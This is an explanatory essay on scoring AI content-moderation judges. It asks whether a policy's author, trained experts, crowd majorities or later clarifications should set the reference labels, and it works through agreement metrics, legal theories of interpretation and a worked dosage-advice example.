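# Whose reading of a content policy should AI judges be scored against?

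## What would make an AI judge's reading of a policy correct?

An AI judge is a language model that receives a content policy and an item, such as a post, a comment or a chatbot's reply, and returns a verdict on whether the item breaks the policy. A content policy is a set of written rules, called clauses, about what users may post or what an AI model may output. Online platforms use AI judges to moderate more material than their staff could read, and AI developers use them to check what their own models produce. The people who build a judge usually track its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with answers that somebody has declared correct, so the measured accuracy depends on how that person read the policy.

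### What the judge receives and returns

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual method behind older moderation software, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) learns to imitate the labels without receiving the policy itself. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, take both the policy and the content as input each time they run, and return a conclusion with a chain of reasoning. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. It makes sense to ask whether a judge of this kind has read a clause correctly, which was hardly a question for a classifier that had only labels to copy.

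In the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI and ROOST, a group that works on open safety tools, recommend giving the judge a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and a few short examples near the boundary. The judge can output only a 0 or 1, or it can include the number of the broken rule, a confidence level and a short rationale. In one sample output, the judge marks a violation because the content compares a protected class to animals. OpenAI and ROOST tell policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", but also to add a route to human review for ambiguous situations, so they evidently expect some wording to leave cases unresolved.

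In an invented example, a developer's policy contains the clause "The assistant must not give dosage advice for prescription medicines." A user with a new prescription asks about the dose, and the assistant relays the dosage information from the leaflet in the packet and adds nothing. The judge receives the clause and the reply and must return 0 or 1.

### Golden sets and reference labels

To score a judge, its developer needs items with reference labels, which are the verdicts that count as correct. A collection of these items kept for testing is called a golden set. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a golden set in which highly trained specialists label the items and settle the hard cases. The company then measures every other labeller, human or machine, against those labels. OpenAI tests gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies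 at once and counts it as accurate on an item only if it matches the golden set under all of them. "Accuracy" in such reports means agreement with the reference labels, and calculating it doesn't check whether the labels themselves are correct.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) took the verdicts of Google's trained policy raters on 50,000 comments as ground truth. To test that decision, two researchers relabelled 500 of the comments using the public policy text, and a third resolved their disagreements. They rejected at most 2 per cent of the "violation" labels under any policy. Of the comments labelled harmless, they thought 8 per cent might break a rule, and they could not decide another 15 per cent without context that the original raters had seen. The team kept the original labels because its own researchers were not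 trained raters. That choice is defensible, but if the researchers were right about the 8 per cent, a judge that applied the policy correctly would be marked wrong on those comments.

In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese-language safety questions, AI models do most of the labelling. Three models give the first verdicts, a fourth decides the cases routed to it, and human reviewers audit a sample. A new judge's score therefore depends in large part on how often it agrees with other AI judges.

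Reference labels can also go out of date while the items stay the same. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the existing golden set, and the company then scores every labeller against only the new labels.

### The arithmetic of agreement

In another invented example, a golden set contains 100 replies, 20 of which have the reference label "violation". A judge flags 25 replies, including 15 of those 20.

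| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 15 | 10 |
| Judge: no violation | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the judge and the label agree, here (15 + 70) / 100, or 85 per cent. It can mislead on its own, because a judge that never flagged anything would still score 80 per cent on this set.

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that match labelled violations, here 15 / 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of labelled violations that the judge flags, here 15 / 20, or 75 per cent. A judge that never flags anything has a recall of zero. A judge can raise its recall by flagging more freely, but this usually lowers its precision. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

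Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two labellers would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 25 per cent of the replies, and 20 per cent are labelled as violations. If these decisions were independent, they would agree on "violation" in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent of cases and on "no violation" in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 per cent, so p_e is 0.65. The observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

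Kappa and raw agreement can rank the same results in opposite orders. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano, acting as the judge, agrees with the human labels on 91.9 per cent of items in one dataset and 93.0 per cent in another, but the kappas are 0.838 and 0.766 respectively. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50 per cent in the first dataset and 70 per cent in the second, so luck could account for much more of the second result.

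Tian and colleagues compute kappa between labellers to measure consistency, and measure correctness separately, against the golden set. They take a low kappa to mean that a policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. When labellers agree with one another but not with the golden set, Tian and colleagues infer a shared mistake, perhaps a systematic misunderstanding of the policy. That inference is sound only if the golden set is right. Labellers who all depart from it in the same way may have misunderstood the clause, or they may have found a more natural reading of its words than the specialists did, and kappa and the score against the golden set would be the same in either case.

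### Misreading the item, or reading the clause differently

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) separates a verdict into two steps. The judge first has to understand the item, then apply the policy to it. Under the policy it uses, the first step assigns a category and a severity level, and the second turns the pair into "safe" or "unsafe". The statement that women have historically faced discrimination falls under violence and hate, but at low severity because it is neutral information. A judge that took it for an attack on women would fail at the first step. Another might understand it correctly but, at the second step, read the policy as forbidding the whole category.

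A judge can go wrong about the dosage reply in both ways. If it misses the mention of the leaflet and reports that the assistant recommended a dose of its own, it has made an error about the item. Anyone can show this by pointing to the reply, whatever they think the clause covers. A judge that describes the reply accurately but counts repeating a leaflet as "advice" has interpreted the clause, and rereading the reply will not settle whether that interpretation is right.

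Some cases can't be decided because facts are missing. Thomas and colleagues could not label the comment "They look like aliens" because they did not know who "they" were. They could have found out from the surrounding conversation, but not from a better-worded policy clause.

An accuracy score does not separate these situations, and it can even reward a misreading. A judge that wrongly finds that the assistant invented a dose will return "violation", and the score will count this as correct if the reference label is also "violation". *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), which draws on work at Reddit, similarly argues that scoring by agreement merges the model's errors, disagreement among moderators and ambiguity in the policy into one signal, although each needs a different response. A written rationale helps a reviewer tell them apart, but the paper also cautions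 that a model's stated reasoning may be a justification after the fact.

The GPT-5-Nano comparison probably contains some of this mixture. The judge's rubric included a clause, added by the deployer, against committing to assist with a request. The people who labelled the two datasets were presumably not applying that clause, so some of the 7 or 8 per cent of disagreements may involve no misreading.

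### Three causes of disagreement between raters

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements between raters by cause and applies the same scheme to human and AI raters.

One cause is operational failure, in which the rater misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. The rater may be told to judge only the model's response but label the whole conversation, including the user's harmful question. In the dosage example, such a rater would mark a violation because the *user* asked for dosage advice. The remedy is better training and quality control. Rewriting the clause would not help, because the rater is applying it to the wrong text.

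Policy ambiguity is a fault in the wording. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language to teach about it is a violation, just as a ban on "dosage advice" leaves open whether repeating a leaflet is. Careful raters who understand the task will keep disagreeing about such a clause, and the remedy is to clarify it. More training helps only if the trainer answers the open question, which in effect amends the policy without recording the change.

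The last cause is value pluralism, where raters hold different views of what is harmful. One may find it patronising to withhold information that the patient already has in the packet. Another may think a chatbot should not discuss doses at all, because a misquoted number can injure somebody. Training cannot correct this because neither rater has made a mistake, and rewording the policy would only favour one view over the other. Oesterling and colleagues call instead for deliberation about how to accommodate the different perspectives. The usual majority vote produces a single label whichever of the three causes is present, so the developer cannot tell from the label which remedy is needed.

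They concede that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is blurry. This matters a good deal for golden sets, because clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values. Whoever adds a definition of "advice" to the dosage clause decides how much risk of a misquoted dose to accept in exchange for easier access to printed information. That person needs the authority to make this choice, even if the change looks like a repair to the wording.

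### Five labels for one reply

Suppose that several readers label the dosage reply, none of whom misreads it.

A literal reader applies the ordinary meaning of the words. To advise is to recommend, and the reply recommends nothing, so this reader could answer "no violation". (Another literal reader could object that telling patients how many tablets to take, when they have asked about the dose, is exactly what people mean by dosage advice.)

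The person who wrote the clause remembers why she wrote it. Suppose an earlier assistant had quoted the leaflet for the wrong strength of tablet, and she wanted every dose to come from a doctor or pharmacist. She would answer "violation", relying on a purpose that the clause's ten words don't state.

Trained policy experts have handled many similar replies and discussed them with each other. They could agree on a working rule that lets the assistant repeat official product information but not tailor a dose to a particular person. They label this reply "no violation". Ten crowd workers with no training in the policy see that the reply mentions a prescription medicine and a number of tablets. Seven of them mark a violation, so the majority label is "violation".

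Six months later the developer clarifies that repeating the manufacturer's printed instructions does not count as dosage advice, though it could as easily have decided the opposite. The label is now "no violation", whatever label the golden set had before.

A judge that returned "no violation" on the first day would be right by three of these labels and wrong by two. The more disputed items like this reply a golden set contains, the more a judge's score can depend on who labelled the set. Developers sometimes use more than one standard together. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), also from Pinterest, describes an AI labeller that must reach a minimum quality on a golden set labelled by policy specialists and also stay within set tolerances of a majority vote among three human reviewers. If the specialists and the majority read a clause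 differently, no labeller can match both.

An authority here is the person, group or text whose reading of a clause determines the reference label. The candidates are the policy's author, trained policy experts who decide by consensus, a majority of crowd workers, the developer through a later clarification, and the text itself. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms generally write policies for their frontline reviewers as black and white codes, to be followed with as little personal judgement as possible. O'Herlihy and Català treat the written rules as the source of truth for checking a decision. But they also say the same rules can support both "remove" and "approve" for a single post, in which case the text doesn't determine the reference label.

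## Does the policy's author decide what a clause means?

The main argument for letting author intent, meaning what the writers of a clause meant it to cover, decide the reference labels is that the judge works for the organisation that wrote the policy. The organisation uses the judge to keep some material off its platform or out of its model's replies. If the clause's writers see a verdict and say they never wanted such items removed, the judge has failed at its job. The organisation also answers for the judge's mistakes and can rewrite the clause whenever it likes, so it would be odd to tell its staff that the judge was right and they were wrong about their own rule.

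The argument is strongest for an internal policy that only staff and software read. Users also rely on a published policy to learn what they may post, and they have only the text to go by. Courts have the same difficulty with statutes. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1899 that "we ask only what the statute means", not what the legislature meant, and the legal scholar Solan notes that lawyers still quote him.

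An organisation can also disown a verdict for reasons that have little to do with the clause. A newspaper may have complained, or a new manager may dislike the result. Regret about a verdict doesn't prove that the judge misread the clause, so an evaluator who relies on author intent has to know which of an author's wishes count.

### What an author means and what she expects

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished what a speaker means by a sentence on one occasion from the sentence's "timeless" meaning. He argued that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. His example was showing a husband either a photograph or a drawing of his wife's affair. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if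 he saw that the artist was trying to tell him something. For Grice, only the drawing means anything in this sense. He was inclined to explain timeless meaning by what people generally intend when they use a sentence, though he knew this was controversial.

The dosage author wanted every dose to come from a doctor or pharmacist, but that wish fits two accounts of what she meant by the clause. She may have used "dosage advice" as shorthand for any statement of a dose, and expected her readers, who had all dealt with the incident of the wrong-strength leaflet, to take it that way. In that case she meant the clause to cover the leaflet reply, even if the ordinary meaning of the words does not.

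The author may instead have used "advice" in its ordinary sense and hoped that banning it would send patients to a pharmacist. Grice holds that only a speaker's primary intention bears on meaning. If a speaker gives a man information to get him to do something, what he is supposed to do is not part of what the speaker meant. Likewise, the patient's trip to the pharmacist is a further effect the author wanted, not part of what she meant. If she labels the leaflet reply a "violation" because it makes that trip less likely, her label reflects what she hoped the clause would achieve, which may be more than she meant by it.

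The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction in his 1997 reply to the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia in the book *A Matter of Interpretation*. Whittington's *Dworkin's "Originalism"* quotes him as separating what the drafters of a constitutional clause intended to say from what they "expected or hoped" would follow from their saying it. Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (2020) illustrate this with a boss who tells an employee to hire the best person for the job and expects that to be his nephew. An employee who hires a better-qualified stranger has done what the boss said. According to the notes, Scalia accepted this distinction but disagreed with Dworkin about how to read abstract words such as "cruel".

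If the dosage author used "advice" in its ordinary sense, she is in the boss's position, and her surprise at a "no violation" verdict isn't evidence against it. But we can't tell from the wording alone whether she did. Dworkin argued that the framers of the US Constitution must have intended broad principles because they chose broad language, and that they would have been more specific if they had wanted a list. Whittington replies that how broad an intention was is a historical question, which needs evidence. The same is true of policies, because a writer in a hurry can use a broad word for a narrow worry or, like the dosage author on the shorthand account, a narrow word for a broad one.

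### Evidence of what the author meant

Grice says that we take a speaker to mean what people normally convey by an expression, unless we have good reason to think she meant something else. When an expression has more than one normal meaning, we look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. If the clause next to the dosage rule told the assistant to help users understand printed medicine information, that would be strong evidence that "advice" does not include quoting a leaflet.

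An organisation can supply four further kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it might be for the dosage clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rationale | A sentence explaining that patients should get doses from a doctor or pharmacist | Gives the aim, which may reach further than the clause |
| Examples in the policy | A quotation from a leaflet, with the verdict "violation" | Helps only with similar cases |
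| Drafting notes | An earlier draft that banned "any mention of a dose" | May record a view that the team abandoned |
| The author's own labels | Her verdicts on 50 replies about medicines | Leaves out her reasons |

The judge usually has only whatever rationale and examples the author put in the policy. An evaluator inside the organisation could consult all four.

Lawyers have long argued about how to use records of this kind. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* advises readers of legislative history to learn the legislature's own rules first, and to give later decisions about the text priority over earlier ones. The abandoned draft of the dosage clause supports a narrow reading if the team dropped "any mention of a dose" because they thought it was too broad. If an editor only wanted a shorter sentence, we learn very little from the change. Solan lists the standard complaints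 against such records: nobody enacted them, they often conflict, and somebody may have planted a remark to influence later readers. A policy writer who lost an argument in a meeting could do the same in the minutes. Bell, another legal scholar, thinks a legislature's explanations deserve weight because it stated them publicly, whatever its members privately wanted. On that view, a rationale printed in the policy should count for more than a note in somebody's files.

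The author's own labels are the most direct evidence about particular items, but Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a bare label hides how the labeller weighed competing considerations. Asking her to explain may not help much, since Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often could not report accurately how they had reached a decision. They instead infer a rater's working rule from the labels, by recording which of 483 safety-related concepts appear in each text and fitting a simple model that predicts the rater's verdicts from those concepts. It predicted the verdicts of AI raters with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They tested the method on raters, not policy authors, but it could in principle reveal that the dosage author flags every reply that mentions a number of tablets, whether or not the assistant recommends anything.

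All this assumes that somebody kept a record. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) examine constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its answers under a list of written principles. They observe that legislatures and government agencies document their rules extensively, whereas the process for writing AI constitutions, as developers then conceived it, left no comparable record. The developers chose the original principles ad hoc, for research purposes. One principle favours the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. An evaluator who wonders whether "polite" rules out a blunt medical warning has no drafting history to consult. He and colleagues add that lawyers who do have such records still disagree about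 how they should be used, so keeping them would not end the argument. Still, a developer could easily save a sentence of rationale and a few labelled cases when it writes a clause.

### Clauses with several authors

There are four main objections to author intent. Two of them, about policies with many authors and about authors who label inconsistently, mostly show that establishing intent takes a lot of work. The other two, about unforeseen cases and undisclosed intentions, are more serious because they identify items on which author intent cannot be the standard for a judge.

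A lawyer, a doctor and a product manager on a policy team may agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it covers. Legal scholars have raised the same problem about legislatures for nearly a century. According to Mac Callum's *Legislative Intent*, Max Radin argued in 1930 that a genuine legislative intent was rare and that the records could not reveal it anyway. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle stated the objection in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*.

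One argument against collective intent comes from the mathematics of voting. McNollgast reports in *Legislative Intent* that many sceptics use Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that majority rule is chaotic. This problem can arise with only three people. Suppose the dosage team ranks three possible rules about leaflets.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Ban all quotation | Allow it with a warning | Allow it freely |
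| Doctor | Allow it with a warning | Allow it freely | Ban all quotation |
| Product manager | Allow it freely | Ban all quotation | Allow it with a warning |

The lawyer and the product manager prefer a ban to a warning. The lawyer and the doctor prefer a warning to free quotation. But the doctor and the product manager prefer free quotation to a ban, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the team votes on the options in pairs and drops the loser each time, the order of the votes determines the winner, so it is hard to see which option the team as a whole "intended".

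One reply is that the three disagree only about leaflets. They may all agree that the assistant must not work out a dose for a particular patient, and if so, the team does have a shared intention about answers that do this.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives a better argument that legislative intent is a fiction. He argues that Congress has no collective intention because it lacks a corporation's structure for delegating decisions, not because it has many members. Most content policies come from companies, which do have that structure. A company can put one person in charge of the dosage clause, and her colleagues can accept her reading as the company's even if they would have preferred another. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects what it calls "cheap intent skepticism" even about Congress. It argues that groups do make decisions, and that "intent"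 refers to the meaning of those decisions, which readers can work out from their context. If the dosage team voted for free quotation under its usual procedure, that is what it decided, even though another order of voting would have produced a different rule.

The objection is stronger when the public wrote the policy. He and colleagues describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the participants' opinion groups were reworded to fit the training format and added to the constitution. The proposer, the hundreds of voters and the editor of such a clause may all have understood it differently, and the voters did not appoint anyone to settle its meaning. Unless the developer takes responsibility for the clause when adopting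 it, there may be no author whose intention could determine the correct label.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose a user photographs a leaflet in Portuguese and asks the assistant to translate it, including the dose. The dosage clause's author never thought about translation. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that otherwise opposed schools of legal thought share the view that a body like Congress has no actual intention about the difficult issues that typically reach a court. Something similar is probably true of disputed items, on which two authorities give different verdicts. If the clause's author had considered translation, she could have added an example, and the dispute might never have arisen. The author may therefore have had no intention about many of the items where an evaluator most needs to know it.

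Still, people can intend a rule to cover cases they never imagined. If the author meant "any statement of a dose", the rule covers a dose translated from Portuguese, just as a ban on dogs covers breeds its author has never heard of. Scalia and Dworkin both thought the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments could apply to devices unknown in the eighteenth century, such as electric cattle prods.

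Scalia and Dworkin differed on how to decide such a case. According to the Pomona notes, Scalia would ask what people at the time would have thought of cattle prods if they had considered them. An evaluator could ask what the dosage clause's author would have thought of translation, but there may be no definite answer. She might have allowed it if a colleague had described a patient who couldn't read the leaflet, and banned it if the colleague had described a mistranslated number. Dworkin would ask whether the punishment really is cruel. In the dosage case, this would mean asking whether translation really is advice, which leaves the decision to the reader instead of the author.

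The evaluator could now ask the policy's author what she meant by the clause. But Grice noticed that when a philosopher explains an unclear passage in his own work, his answer may not report anything he remembers and is "more like a decision" about how to take his words. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a similar case. It presents a dataset of tweets whose arguments leave something unstated. During the first phase of the work, the researchers found it unclear whether abstract political claims counted as "controversial". They settled on content that could influence people's opinions, understanding of events or behavior on either of the dataset's two topics, COVID-19 and immigration, then wrote examples for each subtopic. This was sensible, but it seems to have given the word a boundary that it did not have when they began.

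So this objection succeeds wherever the author had neither a view of the item nor a general intention that covers it. She can still choose a label, and may be entitled to, but a judge that ruled before she did not miss her intention, because she had none. Razeghi goes further and holds that what a principle demands is determined only in relation to the particular case. This seems too strong for the dosage clause, since nobody has to make a new decision about what "advice" means when the assistant tells a patient to double her tablets.

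### Authors who change their labels

A policy's author may mark the leaflet reply "violation" on Monday and "no violation" on Friday. It may seem unfair to score a judge against such inconsistent labels.

Some of these changes will be slips. *ToxiREX (2026)*, a dataset about toxic comments in context, suggests how much apparent disagreement can disappear on review. Before any corrections, its annotators chose identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the variable. After they corrected errors and set aside the cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every variable. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators interpreted the comment differently. This is only indirect evidence about policy authors, since it compares different people rather than one person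 on different days.

Random slips are manageable. Suppose the author has a settled intention about every item but independently mislabels 5 per cent of them each time she labels the set. Two rounds of her labels would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent of items. A judge that always matched her intention would score only about 95 per cent against a single round. If she labels the set three times and keeps the more frequent verdict, the error rate falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. This triples her work, but she could save much of it by relabelling only the disputed items.

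Repetition won't help if she is torn about leaflets and answers each way about half the time, or if she changed her mind between Monday and Friday. The extra rounds still show the evaluator which items she has no stable view of. The evaluator should group those items with the unforeseen cases and not treat the majority of her verdicts as her intention.

### Intentions that the judge never saw

Suppose the story of the wrong-strength leaflet is in a file the judge does not receive. The judge reads the ten words of the clause and returns "no violation", and the author marks this as an error. It seems wrong to blame the judge, because no reader, however capable, could have learned about the incident from those ten words.

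American constitutional lawyers draw a related distinction. According to *What Is Original Public Meaning (2024)*, "public meaning" originally referred to the meaning a written text expresses, as opposed to the framers' secret intent. Grice's account also gives little support to secret intentions. In his view, a speaker who means something intends her audience to recognise that intention and assumes they might. If the dosage author knew that her readers had never heard of the incident and gave them no other clue, she could hardly have used "dosage advice" to mean every statement of a dose.

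The best answer is that a verdict can be wrong for the organisation even when the judge isn't at fault. The company wanted to block the leaflet reply, but it went out. If its managers want to know how often this happens, the author's labels are the right ones to use, provided they understand that the score covers the policy text, the prompt and the judge together. It doesn't measure how well the judge reads the policy.

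An evaluator can separate these by running the judge twice, once with the clause alone and once with the author's rationale added. Suppose the judge matches the author on 60 of 100 disputed items without the rationale and on 85 with it. The gain of 25 items is a rough estimate of how much the policy left out, and the company can keep that gain by adding the rationale to the policy. The judge still disagrees with the author on the other 15 items. It may have misread the reply in some of them, and in others it may have put the ordinary meaning of "advice" ahead of the author's reasons.

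## Should trained policy experts decide by consensus?

Expert consensus is the verdict that people trained on a policy agree on, either at first or after settling their disagreements. Whoever wrote the dosage clause may never have thought about translated leaflets, but the people who apply the clause every day will soon have to decide about one. Pinterest, Google and OpenAI have all tested AI judges against labels from people trained this way.

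Experts often get their authority from the policy's author. Tian and colleagues rank Pinterest's policy experts, who write the policy and have the last word on its meaning, above the specialists who label the golden set. They call a label trustworthy if it reflects the intent of the written policy. Under this arrangement the specialists act on the author's behalf, so if they all agreed on a reading that the policy experts rejected, the specialists would be wrong. But if the author has left, or a committee wrote the clause without agreeing on what it covered, there may be nobody to overrule the specialists, and their consensus then needs a justification that doesn't depend on the author.

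### How experts make a label

According to Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, the company teaches its reviewers the rationale behind its policies as well as the rules, so they start with knowledge that the policy text may leave out. In a careful procedure, two or more experts then label each item without seeing one another's answers. If they differ, they discuss the item or pass it to a senior colleague. For example, one expert might mark the leaflet reply "violation" and another "no violation". When they discuss it, the second might mention a ruling about official product information that she remembers from her training. They would then record "no violation", ideally with the reason.

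Some disagreements have no good resolution. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of posts that combine images and text, had reviewers check whether the rules that apply to a post lead to only one outcome. It dropped items if the policy wording allowed incompatible readings and the ambiguity could not be resolved. It also had experts who took no part in the final decisions label a held-out subset, and scored them against the finished labels. This check is useful because these experts could not rely on their memory of the discussion. However, removing the ambiguous items raises agreement, and a judge's score on the remaining items is weak evidence of how it handles disputed ones.

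Companies audit the finished work in several ways. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes reviewing a sample of decisions a second time and sending items with known answers through the ordinary queue. These test items are in effect a golden set for human reviewers, who should not be able to recognise them. User appeals provide further evidence, mainly about content that moderators should have left alone.

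### What more experts add

A panel makes fewer mistakes than one person. When Tian and colleagues at Pinterest checked ordinary reviewers against the specialists' labels on adult content, the majority verdict of three reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the verdict of one, and its recall was 4 points higher. A panel's verdict is also easier to repeat than one that relies on the policy author's memory, which no one else can be trained to replace. A company can train new experts and check whether they assign the same labels.

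Adding experts doesn't correct mistakes they all make. Suppose each expert independently slips on 5 per cent of items, and their shared training has taught them all to misread 4 per cent of items in the same way. A single expert's label is then wrong on about 8.6 per cent of items. A majority vote of three lowers this to about 4.7 per cent, but even a very large panel would still be wrong on 4 per cent.

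Their agreement rate would not reveal a shared misreading. Two of these experts would agree on 90.5 per cent of items whether or not their training had taught them to misread 40 per cent of items. Two rounds of labels from an author who slips equally often would agree at the same rate. TSPA gives two examples of how a whole group can make the same mistakes: an office may not receive a training update properly, or the teams in one country may share a cultural bias.

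### Accuracy as agreement with an auditor

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) says that two people who review the same post should in theory always make the same decision, but that judgments can vary if a policy isn't prescriptive enough. At that time, the company audited a sample of decisions every week, audited the auditors, and held weekly meetings where reviewers could question policy experts. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* also says that reviewers should in theory reach the same decision, and adds that audits can reveal gaps in the policy.

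In *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) described how one contractor, Cognizant, applied this system in Phoenix. "Accuracy" was the share of the contractor's audited decisions that Facebook employees agreed with. The target was 95 per cent, and the site was at about 92 per cent when Newton wrote. One moderator, whom he calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week, of which a second Cognizant employee reviewed 50 or 60. Facebook employees then checked some of those reviews. Miguel also lost marks if he removed the right post for the wrong reason.

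Miguel thought the accuracy score was fake. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton, and if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. He was right that the score could not detect a mistake he shared with the auditor. But it does measure how often people working from the same rules differed, which was on roughly 8 per cent of audited decisions. That figure includes slips and disagreements about the reason for a removal.

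The score is much less informative about one person in one week. If auditors would endorse 95 per cent of a moderator's decisions in the long run, a random sample of 55 would usually score between 89 and 100 per cent. Yet Newton reports that moderators could lose their jobs after a handful of errors in a week. A report on content moderation from NYU Stern (2024) says that disputes with quality-control reviewers take time and contribute to a rancorous atmosphere. A moderator in this position has good reason to learn how the auditor reads a clause, whether or not that reading is a good one.

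Agreement can be lower when raters grade how far a reply complies with a policy. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings under four policies, one of which limited medical guidance, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls towards 0 as differences between raters grow relative to differences between items. The human raters averaged 0.630 with each other, and the paper's moderation model reached 0.624 with them. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable target for imitation but doesn't show that the model or the people applied the policies correctly.

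### Guidance that the judge does not receive

Experts often work from more than the text in an AI judge's prompt. Tian and colleagues explain that Pinterest translates its broad public guidelines into detailed internal policies for its reviewers. Newton reports that Facebook's moderators had the public standards, a longer internal version and 15,000 words of commentary called "Known Questions".

This material can change a verdict. Facebook's moderators had always removed the statement "I hate all men". In January 2019 the company told them to take recent romantic upheaval into account, so a user who had just broken up with her boyfriend could now say it. Nobody could work out this exception from a ban on expressing hatred towards a gender. If experts label such a post after the update, a judge given only the ban will be marked wrong for applying it as written.

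Other expert verdicts look arbitrary but follow from a definition. Miguel had to leave up "Autistic people should be sterilized", although it seemed offensive to him, because Facebook did not treat autism as a protected characteristic. He would have removed the same statement about men. Here the experts' advantage over an AI judge is knowing the definition of "protected characteristic". The company can easily add that definition to the prompt, and the judge could then reach both verdicts.

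Thomas and colleagues gave their judge a version of Google's public policies but not the surrounding conversation that the trained raters had seen. The judge matched 90 to 99 per cent of the raters' labels, depending on the policy. Some of its apparent errors may come from lacking that context.

An evaluator could test for this by giving a few experienced readers from outside the company exactly what the judge receives. If they also disagree with the experts' labels on an item, the judge's "error" probably reflects missing guidance or context.

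### Reading the text or imitating the trainers

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a method in which policy experts label a small golden set, GPT-4 labels the same items without seeing their answers, and the experts use the discrepancies to revise the policy. OpenAI also published a chart comparing the model with human moderators. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the chart shows that GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators. Well-trained moderators did better in every area OpenAI tested, often by a small margin.

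This result concerns an early model, and Thomas and colleagues noted that OpenAI had published no experimental details. It still raises the question of what the additional training taught moderators. They may have learned to read the clauses more carefully, or, if the reference labels came from their trainers or their trainers' colleagues, they may have learned how that group tends to decide.

A company could test whether training teaches moderators to read the clause better by training two groups separately. If one trainer teaches that repeating a leaflet is dosage advice and another teaches that it isn't, each group might afterwards match its own trainer on 95 per cent of leaflet replies, and both courses would look successful. But a moderator from one group would agree with one from the other on only about 10 per cent of these replies. If the training had taught them to read the clause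 better, the two groups should have moved closer together.

It is easier to run this kind of experiment on an AI judge. Thomas and colleagues kept the policy text fixed and added five comments similar in meaning to the one under review, each with its verdict from the human raters. In another version, they deliberately reversed one of the five verdicts. These are the accuracies of the larger of their two models:

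| Policy | Policy text only | Five rated comments added | One of the five verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Violent extremism | 88.1% | 91.1% | 86.6% |
| Harassment | 87.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Election misinformation | 98.3% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

The raters' verdicts improved accuracy under three of the four policies. With one verdict reversed, the model did worse under every policy than it had with the text alone, so it must sometimes have followed the examples when the text would have led it to the right label. The experiment shows that a judge can gain several points of "accuracy" with no change to the policy it is supposed to be reading, though it doesn't show that human trainees also follow examples over the text.

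OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the model when it reasons directly from a policy, even though the classifiers learn only from the labels. The model may not interpret the policy well enough, or the labels may contain conventions that nobody wrote into the policy but that a classifier can learn from examples.

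The experts can reasonably adopt a convention like this, because they have to choose a rule if the dosage clause is unclear and they need to treat all leaflets alike. But the company should give the judge that rule before counting a different verdict as a misreading, just as it should with an author's unstated reasons.

### Several policies at once

In October 2025 OpenAI reported these results on its internal test, in which an item counts only if the model matches the golden labels under every policy:

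| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
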